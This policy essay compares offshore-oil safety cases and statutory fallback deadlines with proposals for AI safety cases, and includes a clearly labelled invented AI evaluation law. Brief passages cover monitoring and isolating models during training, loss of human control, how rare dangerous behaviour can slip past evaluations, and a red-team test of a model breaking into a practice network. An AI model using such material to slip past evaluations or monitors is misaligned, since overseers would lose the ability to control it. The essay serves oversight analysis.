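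*Experiences of U.K. safety changes* (Knott, 1993) reports that in September 1993, ten weeks before the deadline, offshore operators had submitted fewer than a quarter of their safety cases. In another industry, that figure might have become the main argument for a postponement. The government kept the date, and Hansard's *Offshore safety* records that 214 of the 215 expected cases arrived on time and that the last was delayed on its way from Norway. Most companies had planned to submit close to the deadline, so the low count in September was a poor guide to whether they could meet it.

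The industry hadn't asked for much more time. In 1992 the head of the operators' association said he was confident that operators could meet the submission dates, although he thought preparing the cases could cost £2 billion to £5 billion. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) later estimated the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, including improvements to the installations. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same work or years.

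The methods were also immature. Operators used numerical risk assessments to estimate how often accidents would happen and how many people they would kill. In 1995 HSE still listed doubts about the models and data behind these estimates, and found no meaningful performance standards for equipment such as fire and gas detectors. It planned to work on these problems with the industry after the compliance date. This was possible because the law required an outcome, reducing the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable, and let operators choose how to show they had achieved it.

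Hudson, writing from within the regulator (HSE) after the first year, called assessment a huge undertaking in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. HSE had planned to complete 118 assessments of existing installations by the end of March 1995, but it had completed 92 and accepted 89 cases. It still had more than half of the cases to decide, with eight months left before the compliance date.

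HSE met the deadline. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reports that it had accepted 225 cases by 30 November 1995. From April it had accepted about 17 cases a month, three times its earlier rate. Some of these were probably close to a decision by March, but the increase suggests that HSE was under pressure too. It refused none, and it accepted many because operators had promised improvements they had no time to make before the deadline.

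HSE's reviews led to some changes even though it never refused a safety case. A critic could still doubt that it had real power to stop anyone, because the country would have lost oil and jobs at once if a platform had closed. In Kleit's model, that kind of harm makes governments reluctant to enforce a deadline. HSE had told operators of more than 500 problems that might prevent acceptance, and discussed them until it was satisfied. In a small sample, about 10% of the problems it raised led to physical changes or significant changes in management, and the rest led only to clearer arguments or more information. One owner could not show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable and wouldn't commit to upgrading it. It withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

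HSE also compared the operators' own risk estimates for 13 installations before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19 (about 70%). Three old platforms accounted for most of the fall, and HSE warned that some of the improvements were made for commercial reasons or followed from other safety work after Piper Alpha. The figures are weak evidence of lives saved because they are forecasts by companies that wanted HSE to accept their cases.

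The rules worked less well for platforms that companies were still designing. HSE found that some operators submitted safety cases for these platforms too late to influence the design. Early safety cases contained little detail, and by the time operators could add it, they had already made many of the important decisions. Anyone writing a safety case for training a new AI model would have the same difficulty, since they can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet.

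### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, nevertheless argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

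卜 describes how the company's guidelines are meant to work. The safety case covers how staff train the model to behave well, isolate it from other systems, and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run.

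Under these guidelines, training has to wait for the evidence, as operators of new platforms had to under the offshore rules. The guidelines also partly address HSE's problem with early designs, because a developer has to update the argument as the run continues. But OpenAI's own executives hold the veto, whereas oil companies had to convince a regulator. Auditors would get enough access to check the case, but no power to stop the run. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines in September, and wrote in November that its new processes, including safety cases, were slowing its releases.

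The company also wants rules that bind its competitors. It says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other developers followed comparable standards. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had already called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. This fits Puller's model, in which a firm that has already prepared gains from a standard its rivals must meet. OpenAI's position also makes a united industry campaign for delay less likely, at least while the company keeps to its own rules.

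### Whether anyone can judge the argument

To decide whether a model may proceed, a regulator must be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. Judging a safety case is easiest when the model is too weak to do much harm. When AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, began planning its research on safety cases, it explained that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. For those models, a developer could rely on tests showing that the ability was missing, but a much more capable model would need a different argument.

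That point may already have come for attacks on computer networks. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The developer of such a model has to argue that the model won't misuse its capabilities or that safeguards will stop it, and either claim is much harder to test.

Part of the difficulty is that a failure may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use, as Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of researchers' views. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million, and evaluators test 100,000 conversations. They have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model each month, it will behave dangerously in about 100 of them.

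The collection also raises the worry that people assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe it. OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible precaution, but its author would work for the company and know how a failed case would hurt it. An outside assessor wouldn't have that problem, but would depend on the developer for much of its evidence, as HSE depended on the operators' own risk estimates.

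Researchers are still working out what a convincing safety case would contain. The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* said such cases could be useful to both companies and governments, but listed work that had to come first. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still called the debate "nascent" and set out to rethink its foundations. A developer could cite either paper to argue that a legal requirement would be premature.

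The strength of that argument depends on what happens in the meantime. If developers could not train or release a more capable model until someone was able to judge its safety case, the immaturity of the research would give them a reason to fund more of it. Refusing a new model would also be easier for a regulator than closing a working platform would have been for HSE. People would lose the benefits they expected from the new model, but they could keep using existing models.

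## Legal designs that make deadlines harder to postpone

Unless a law requires approval before sale, a firm that isn't ready to comply can keep selling its old product until the compliance date. Legislators can reduce that advantage without requiring approval for every product.

### Fallback rules for late agencies

Congress often gives agencies deadlines, and agencies usually miss them. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) cites a study of rules from 1988 to 2003 in which agencies met 27% of their statutory deadlines. Having a deadline sped up a rule by about 100 days on average. A court can order a late agency to act, but can't tell it what to decide.

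An *automatic fallback rule*, which American lawyers call a hammer, is a simple rule that the legislature writes into the statute. It takes effect on a set day, without court action, unless the agency has issued its own rule by then.

Suppose the heater law required an expensive off-the-shelf sensor whenever the agency's standard was late. Meeting the agency's standard would cost the heater maker about $28 million a year, including the lost return on the money it spends on tooling. If the sensor cost $40 million a year, each year of delay would cost the maker an extra $12 million instead of saving it $28 million. It would then have good reason to hand over its test data.

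After EPA missed earlier deadlines for regulating hazardous waste, Congress wrote automatic bans into the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. The amendments banned companies from disposing of certain wastes on land unless EPA decided within 32 months, or 45 months for some waste injected into deep wells, that a ban was unnecessary. Tai (2016) reports that EPA met every deadline backed by a ban.

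The ban also reversed the usual incentive to sue, because a company that got EPA's rule overturned would face the ban. In 1990 the head of the Hazardous Waste Treatment Council told Congress that companies had produced treatment data in amounts EPA could never have obtained otherwise. The council's members sold waste treatment and gained from strict rules, but his claim is consistent with the incentives the ban created.

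EPA was much worse at meeting deadlines without the threat of a ban. The law gave EPA six months to set treatment standards for wastes it classified as hazardous after 1984, but imposed no automatic ban if the agency was late. EPA missed these deadlines, according to its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. An environmental group sued, and EPA issued the outstanding standards in four stages between 1991 and 1998. EPA also had far less time for these wastes than for the earlier ones, so the lack of a ban may not fully explain the difference.

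### The food labels of 1992

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 had a milder fallback. If FDA did not finish its rules by 8 November 1992, the ones it had proposed a year earlier would count as final.

FDA missed the deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Label Rules Take Effect as Dietary Fat Dispute Is Unsettled* reports that the administration could not agree on changes to the proposed rules and let them take effect without improvements that both health officials and food companies wanted. A senator blamed the meat industry, which denied responsibility. Final rules soon replaced the proposals. HHS's announcement *Labeling for Processed Foods* (1992) shows that the administration had agreed on them by 2 December. FDA published them in January, before any company had to use the new labels.

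FDA said the fallback had fully achieved its purpose. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, agreed that it pushed the agency to settle the main questions, and found that it strengthened FDA's position against both the food industry and other parts of the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, Magill also found that the fallback led FDA to neglect other duties and leave decisions to junior staff, and arguably gave it too little time for some scientific questions.

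The fallback did not protect the compliance date. In February 1992 food processors said they could not change their labels by May 1993 and asked for another year, as the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1992) reported. The Mercatus Center's *Retrospective Analysis of the Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act* shows that the health claim rules took effect in May 1993, but nutrition labels became compulsory only in May 1994. A law with a fallback for a late standard therefore also needs to limit the lead-in period.

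The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, set two deadlines for mortgage rules. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, explains that strict lending standards would take effect automatically unless a new consumer agency issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Those rules then had to take effect within a year of being issued. Lenders supplied data, won looser fee limits for small loans, and didn't sue.

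Lipton contrasts this with the same act's limit on the debit card fees that shops pay. Congress set no default figure. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, and the rule is still in court. Lipton suspects that the Federal Reserve raised the cap because it feared the banks would sue. But the groups that sued in 2011 represented retailers, who wanted lower fees, so this is an imperfect example of an industry with nothing to lose. Mortgage lenders may also have been unusually cooperative so soon after the crisis.

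A fallback for a missed deadline has to affect the firms that would benefit from delay. Congress once withheld part of certain transport offices' budgets until they issued a rule. This put pressure on officials, but an industry that wanted the rule delayed would have lost nothing.

### Charging firms that miss the date

A fallback rule does not help when the standard is finished but a firm isn't ready to meet it. In 1973 EPA was unwilling to penalise Chrysler because the only penalty available might have closed the company. In 1977 Congress created a milder penalty for makers of heavy engines, the *nonconformance penalty*. A manufacturer that misses a new emission limit can keep selling its engines if it pays a charge on each one. The charge rises over time and must remove the manufacturer's advantage over competitors that complied. EPA also sets an upper limit on emissions, which manufacturers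 cannot pay to exceed.

If the heater maker sells a million heaters a year, a charge of $28 each would cancel its gain from being late. The government could enforce this without closing a factory, so the threat would be more credible. But if the maker paid instead of complying, its heaters would still cause $60 million of harm a year, and society would be $32 million a year worse off. A charge of $60 per heater would match the harm, and only a firm with very high compliance costs would choose to pay it.

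Competitors of the truck maker Navistar met the 2010 nitrogen oxide limit by treating exhaust gases with a urea solution. Navistar tried to do without it and was running out of emission credits by January 2012, when EPA let it keep selling its engines for a charge of up to $1,919 per engine. Competitors that had paid for the cleaner equipment sued. That June, in *Mack Trucks v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the charge because EPA had skipped public comment without good cause. EPA then set a new maximum of $3,775 for the heaviest engines.

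Navistar announced in July that it would adopt its competitors' technology. The charge kept the company in business while it switched, but the lawsuit may have done as much to make it switch.

The charge's main weakness is that EPA has to estimate compliance costs that manufacturers know better. EPA nearly doubled the maximum charge within eight months. If the charge is too low, manufacturers can save money by paying it instead of complying. This may happen with 2027 truck engines, because the likely charge is below the estimated cost of complying.

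### Making a delay less valuable

Milestones help a regulator find unprepared firms early, as they did before the second deadline for train braking. If the regulator publishes each company's progress, a firm whose competitors are finishing can't easily claim that the whole industry is stuck. But firms may aim for whatever the regulator counts.

Interim duties reduce the harm during a lead-in period. Suppose a heavier base would prevent half of the heater fires for $7 million a year. If the law required the base until the switch became compulsory, another year's delay would save the maker $21 million instead of $28 million and cost the public $30 million instead of $60 million. But the interim duty also makes the next postponement easier to defend, because the final standard has less benefit left to add, as with car emissions after 1975.

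Exemptions for existing products need an end date in the statute. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out existing single-hulled ones by age and size, with a final date of January 2015, which Congress kept. The same act gave the Coast Guard a year to set standards for tank-level monitoring devices. The Coast Guard missed that deadline, and in 2000 a court ordered it to act. The tanker end date needed no further decision by an agency, which is probably part of the reason it stayed in place. However, it allowed some owners 25 years, and a shorter period would have forced them to scrap ships that were still usable.

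### A public substitute for a late standard

When a standards committee is late, the government can publish a substitute. Article 41 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission write *common specifications* if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and the Commission expects no suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. A supplier that follows the specifications is presumed to comply, as it would be if it followed a standard; otherwise it must show that its own solution is at least as good.

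Article 41 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline. This gives companies on the standards committees a reason to finish, since they lose control of the text if the Commission writes it. But Article 41 does not require the Commission to act. After CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, the Commission proposed a postponement instead of relying on its own specifications.

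The Commission can be late too. It issued common specifications for high-risk diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV, in July 2022, more than five weeks after the law on those tests began to apply. It also has fewer technical experts than the industry, and suppliers may have to redo work when the harmonised standard replaces the Commission's version. A stronger law would require the Commission to publish specifications a fixed time, perhaps nine months, before the compliance date, and give it the money to prepare them while the committee is still working.

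### Publishing what a postponement costs

Before an agency postpones a deadline, the law could require it to publish what the delay would save firms and what everyone else would lose. The FDA did this for its farm water rule, but the European Commission published no new impact assessment when it extended the medical-device deadline.

A first estimate of the loss from a delay might take little work. For the new nutrition labels, the agricultural economist Frazao reported a government forecast of $5.6 billion in health benefits over 20 years, at a cost of $2.8 billion. Spread evenly, the benefits come to $280 million a year. The true loss from starting the labels a year late was probably different, because people take time to change their diets, some rules started on schedule, and companies saved money by using up old labels. Still, a figure like this would have given opponents of the delay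 something specific to argue about.

The estimate should include harm from products that become exempt because the date has moved. The agency should also explain why firms could not use the time they already had. Outsiders need access to the data and time to respond. In an emergency, the agency could publish a rough estimate first and correct it later. These steps would not expose an agency that delays by never proposing a rule, so reviewing neglected petitions would still be useful.

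### Objections to these designs

Legislators delegate technical rules because they lack the expertise to write them. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, warns that a fallback they write may therefore be poorly written, and that it could lock in a bad policy when an agency is late through no fault of its own. Legislators may also be unable to agree on the details, and the 1984 waste law shows that they may need many. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, an article on that law, says parts of the statute read like a package of agency regulations.

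*Reforming Regulation* (2016), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports stronger regulation, argues that crude fallbacks help because they push an industry to accept something more workable. But Sylvester notes that the default must be unpleasant enough to make the agency act without being so harsh that Congress would oppose it taking effect. A ban on all heaters would fail this test, because nobody would expect the legislature to leave people without heating. A fallback that can safely run for a year or two is more believable. Under the 1984 law, for example, if EPA was late, businesses that produced small amounts of hazardous waste had to track waste sent elsewhere and use approved sites.

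Hurried standards can also favour firms that already comply. An agency with little time may copy the method of whichever company is furthest ahead, even if a cheaper method is nearly ready. A standard that specifies the result and lets firms choose the method reduces this risk. A scheduled review after two years would help correct errors, provided the existing rule stays in force during the review.

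Society is sometimes better off if a regulator doesn't commit to a standard in advance. Theilen and Tomori (2023), in *Regulatory commitment versus non-commitment*, model a market with petrol and electric cars in which a regulator limits total emissions. If it commits to the limit before carmakers invest in cleaner petrol engines, emissions are lower and people buy more electric cars. If it sets the limit afterwards, people buy more cars overall and, when pollution does severe damage, society is better off than with an early commitment. Carmakers still have a reason to invest, because they expect a tight limit and cleaner engines let them sell more cars under it. In Kleit's model, by contrast, an unprepared firm can expect relief. Flexibility therefore looks better when firms believe the regulator will be strict.

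The hardest objection to these designs is that a legislature can always change its own law. In 1992 Congress gave makers of vitamins and other dietary supplements a one-year moratorium on the food-labelling law, according to FDA. The trade publication The Tan Sheet reported that FDA's June proposals would become final if the agency did not finish new rules by the end of 1993. This fallback limited the delay, but supplement makers used the time to change the rules they would face, and in October 1994 Congress passed a law much friendlier to them.

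No clause can prevent a legislature from voting to postpone a deadline. But if a fallback rule takes effect when an agency misses its deadline, those who want a delay must win a vote rather than wait for the agency to be late. A charge on firms that comply late also weakens the argument that the legislature must postpone the deadline or see factories close.

### The AI evaluation law, rewritten

The original version of the invented AI law gave developers no duties until July 2030. The rewritten law, also passed in January 2027, starts with duties that developers can already meet. The costs below are also invented and assume 60 new models and major updates a year.

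| Duty | Start | Cost to developers | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours; run existing tests on new models and send in the results | April 2027 | $1m per model, $60m a year in total | $5m a year to read reports and follow them up |
| Get approval for the highest-risk uses | January 2028 | $30m for each month a typical model waits | $20m a year for 40 specialists |
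| Have new models tested by outside evaluators | July 2029 | $3m per model under the agency's standard, $5m under the default | $10m to write the standard |
| Have older models tested or withdraw them | July 2030 | $3m per model, or the lost sales | $2m to check updates and withdrawals |

Large developers already run many tests, so the April 2027 duty would cost them less than the table suggests. The agency would use the results to learn which tests work before writing its standard. The law would not treat a pass as proof of safety.

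That standard is due in July 2028. If it is late, a default test written into the law applies from July 2029 until the agency finishes. In that test, an outside team has four weeks to try to get the model, with its safeguards on, to break into a practice network. The team builds a new network each time so that developers can't train their models on it. If the model breaks in, the developer has to improve the safeguards and have the model retested before release. The test is crude, since a harmless model could fail because the network was badly built. But the default would cost the industry $120 million a year more than the agency's standard, so developers would have reason to help the agency finish.

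Developers would need approval only for uses such as letting a model work on outside networks without human supervision, or selling a version without its safeguards against hacking. The requirement would also apply to uses inside the company. The developer would submit a safety case, and silence from the agency would never count as consent. A slow agency could do real damage. If such uses brought in a tenth of the revenue from a model that earns $300 million a month, each month's wait would cost the developer $30 million. Application fees should pay for the agency's specialists so that a budget cut couldn't stop approvals, and the agency should publish how long each application has waited.

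Models already on sale in July 2029 would get 12 months to comply. An update would need a test if it differed substantially from the last tested version. Customers who had built products on an old model might have to replace it at short notice. If 20 older models were still on sale, evaluators would have to test 80 models that year. At five models per team, that would take 16 teams instead of the ten in the earlier example. Evaluation companies could plan for this if the date were fixed. The agency should publish the number of qualified teams every quarter.

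Some developers might still not find an evaluator in time. A developer that had booked a test six months ahead could release its model for ordinary uses while it waited, provided existing tests had found no dangerous abilities. It would pay a monthly charge equal to its profit from the model, and the money would go towards training evaluators. A developer that had not booked would have to wait. Paying the charge would not allow a developer to release its model for the highest-risk uses, because a payment can't undo a catastrophe.

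The agency would have no power to move any of these dates. If legislators wanted to move one, the agency would have to publish an estimate of the cost before they voted, although they could also repeal that requirement. The incident reports and existing tests would continue during any postponement. If the dates held, the last exempt models would have to pass a test or leave the market in July 2030, the month the original law would have first covered new models.
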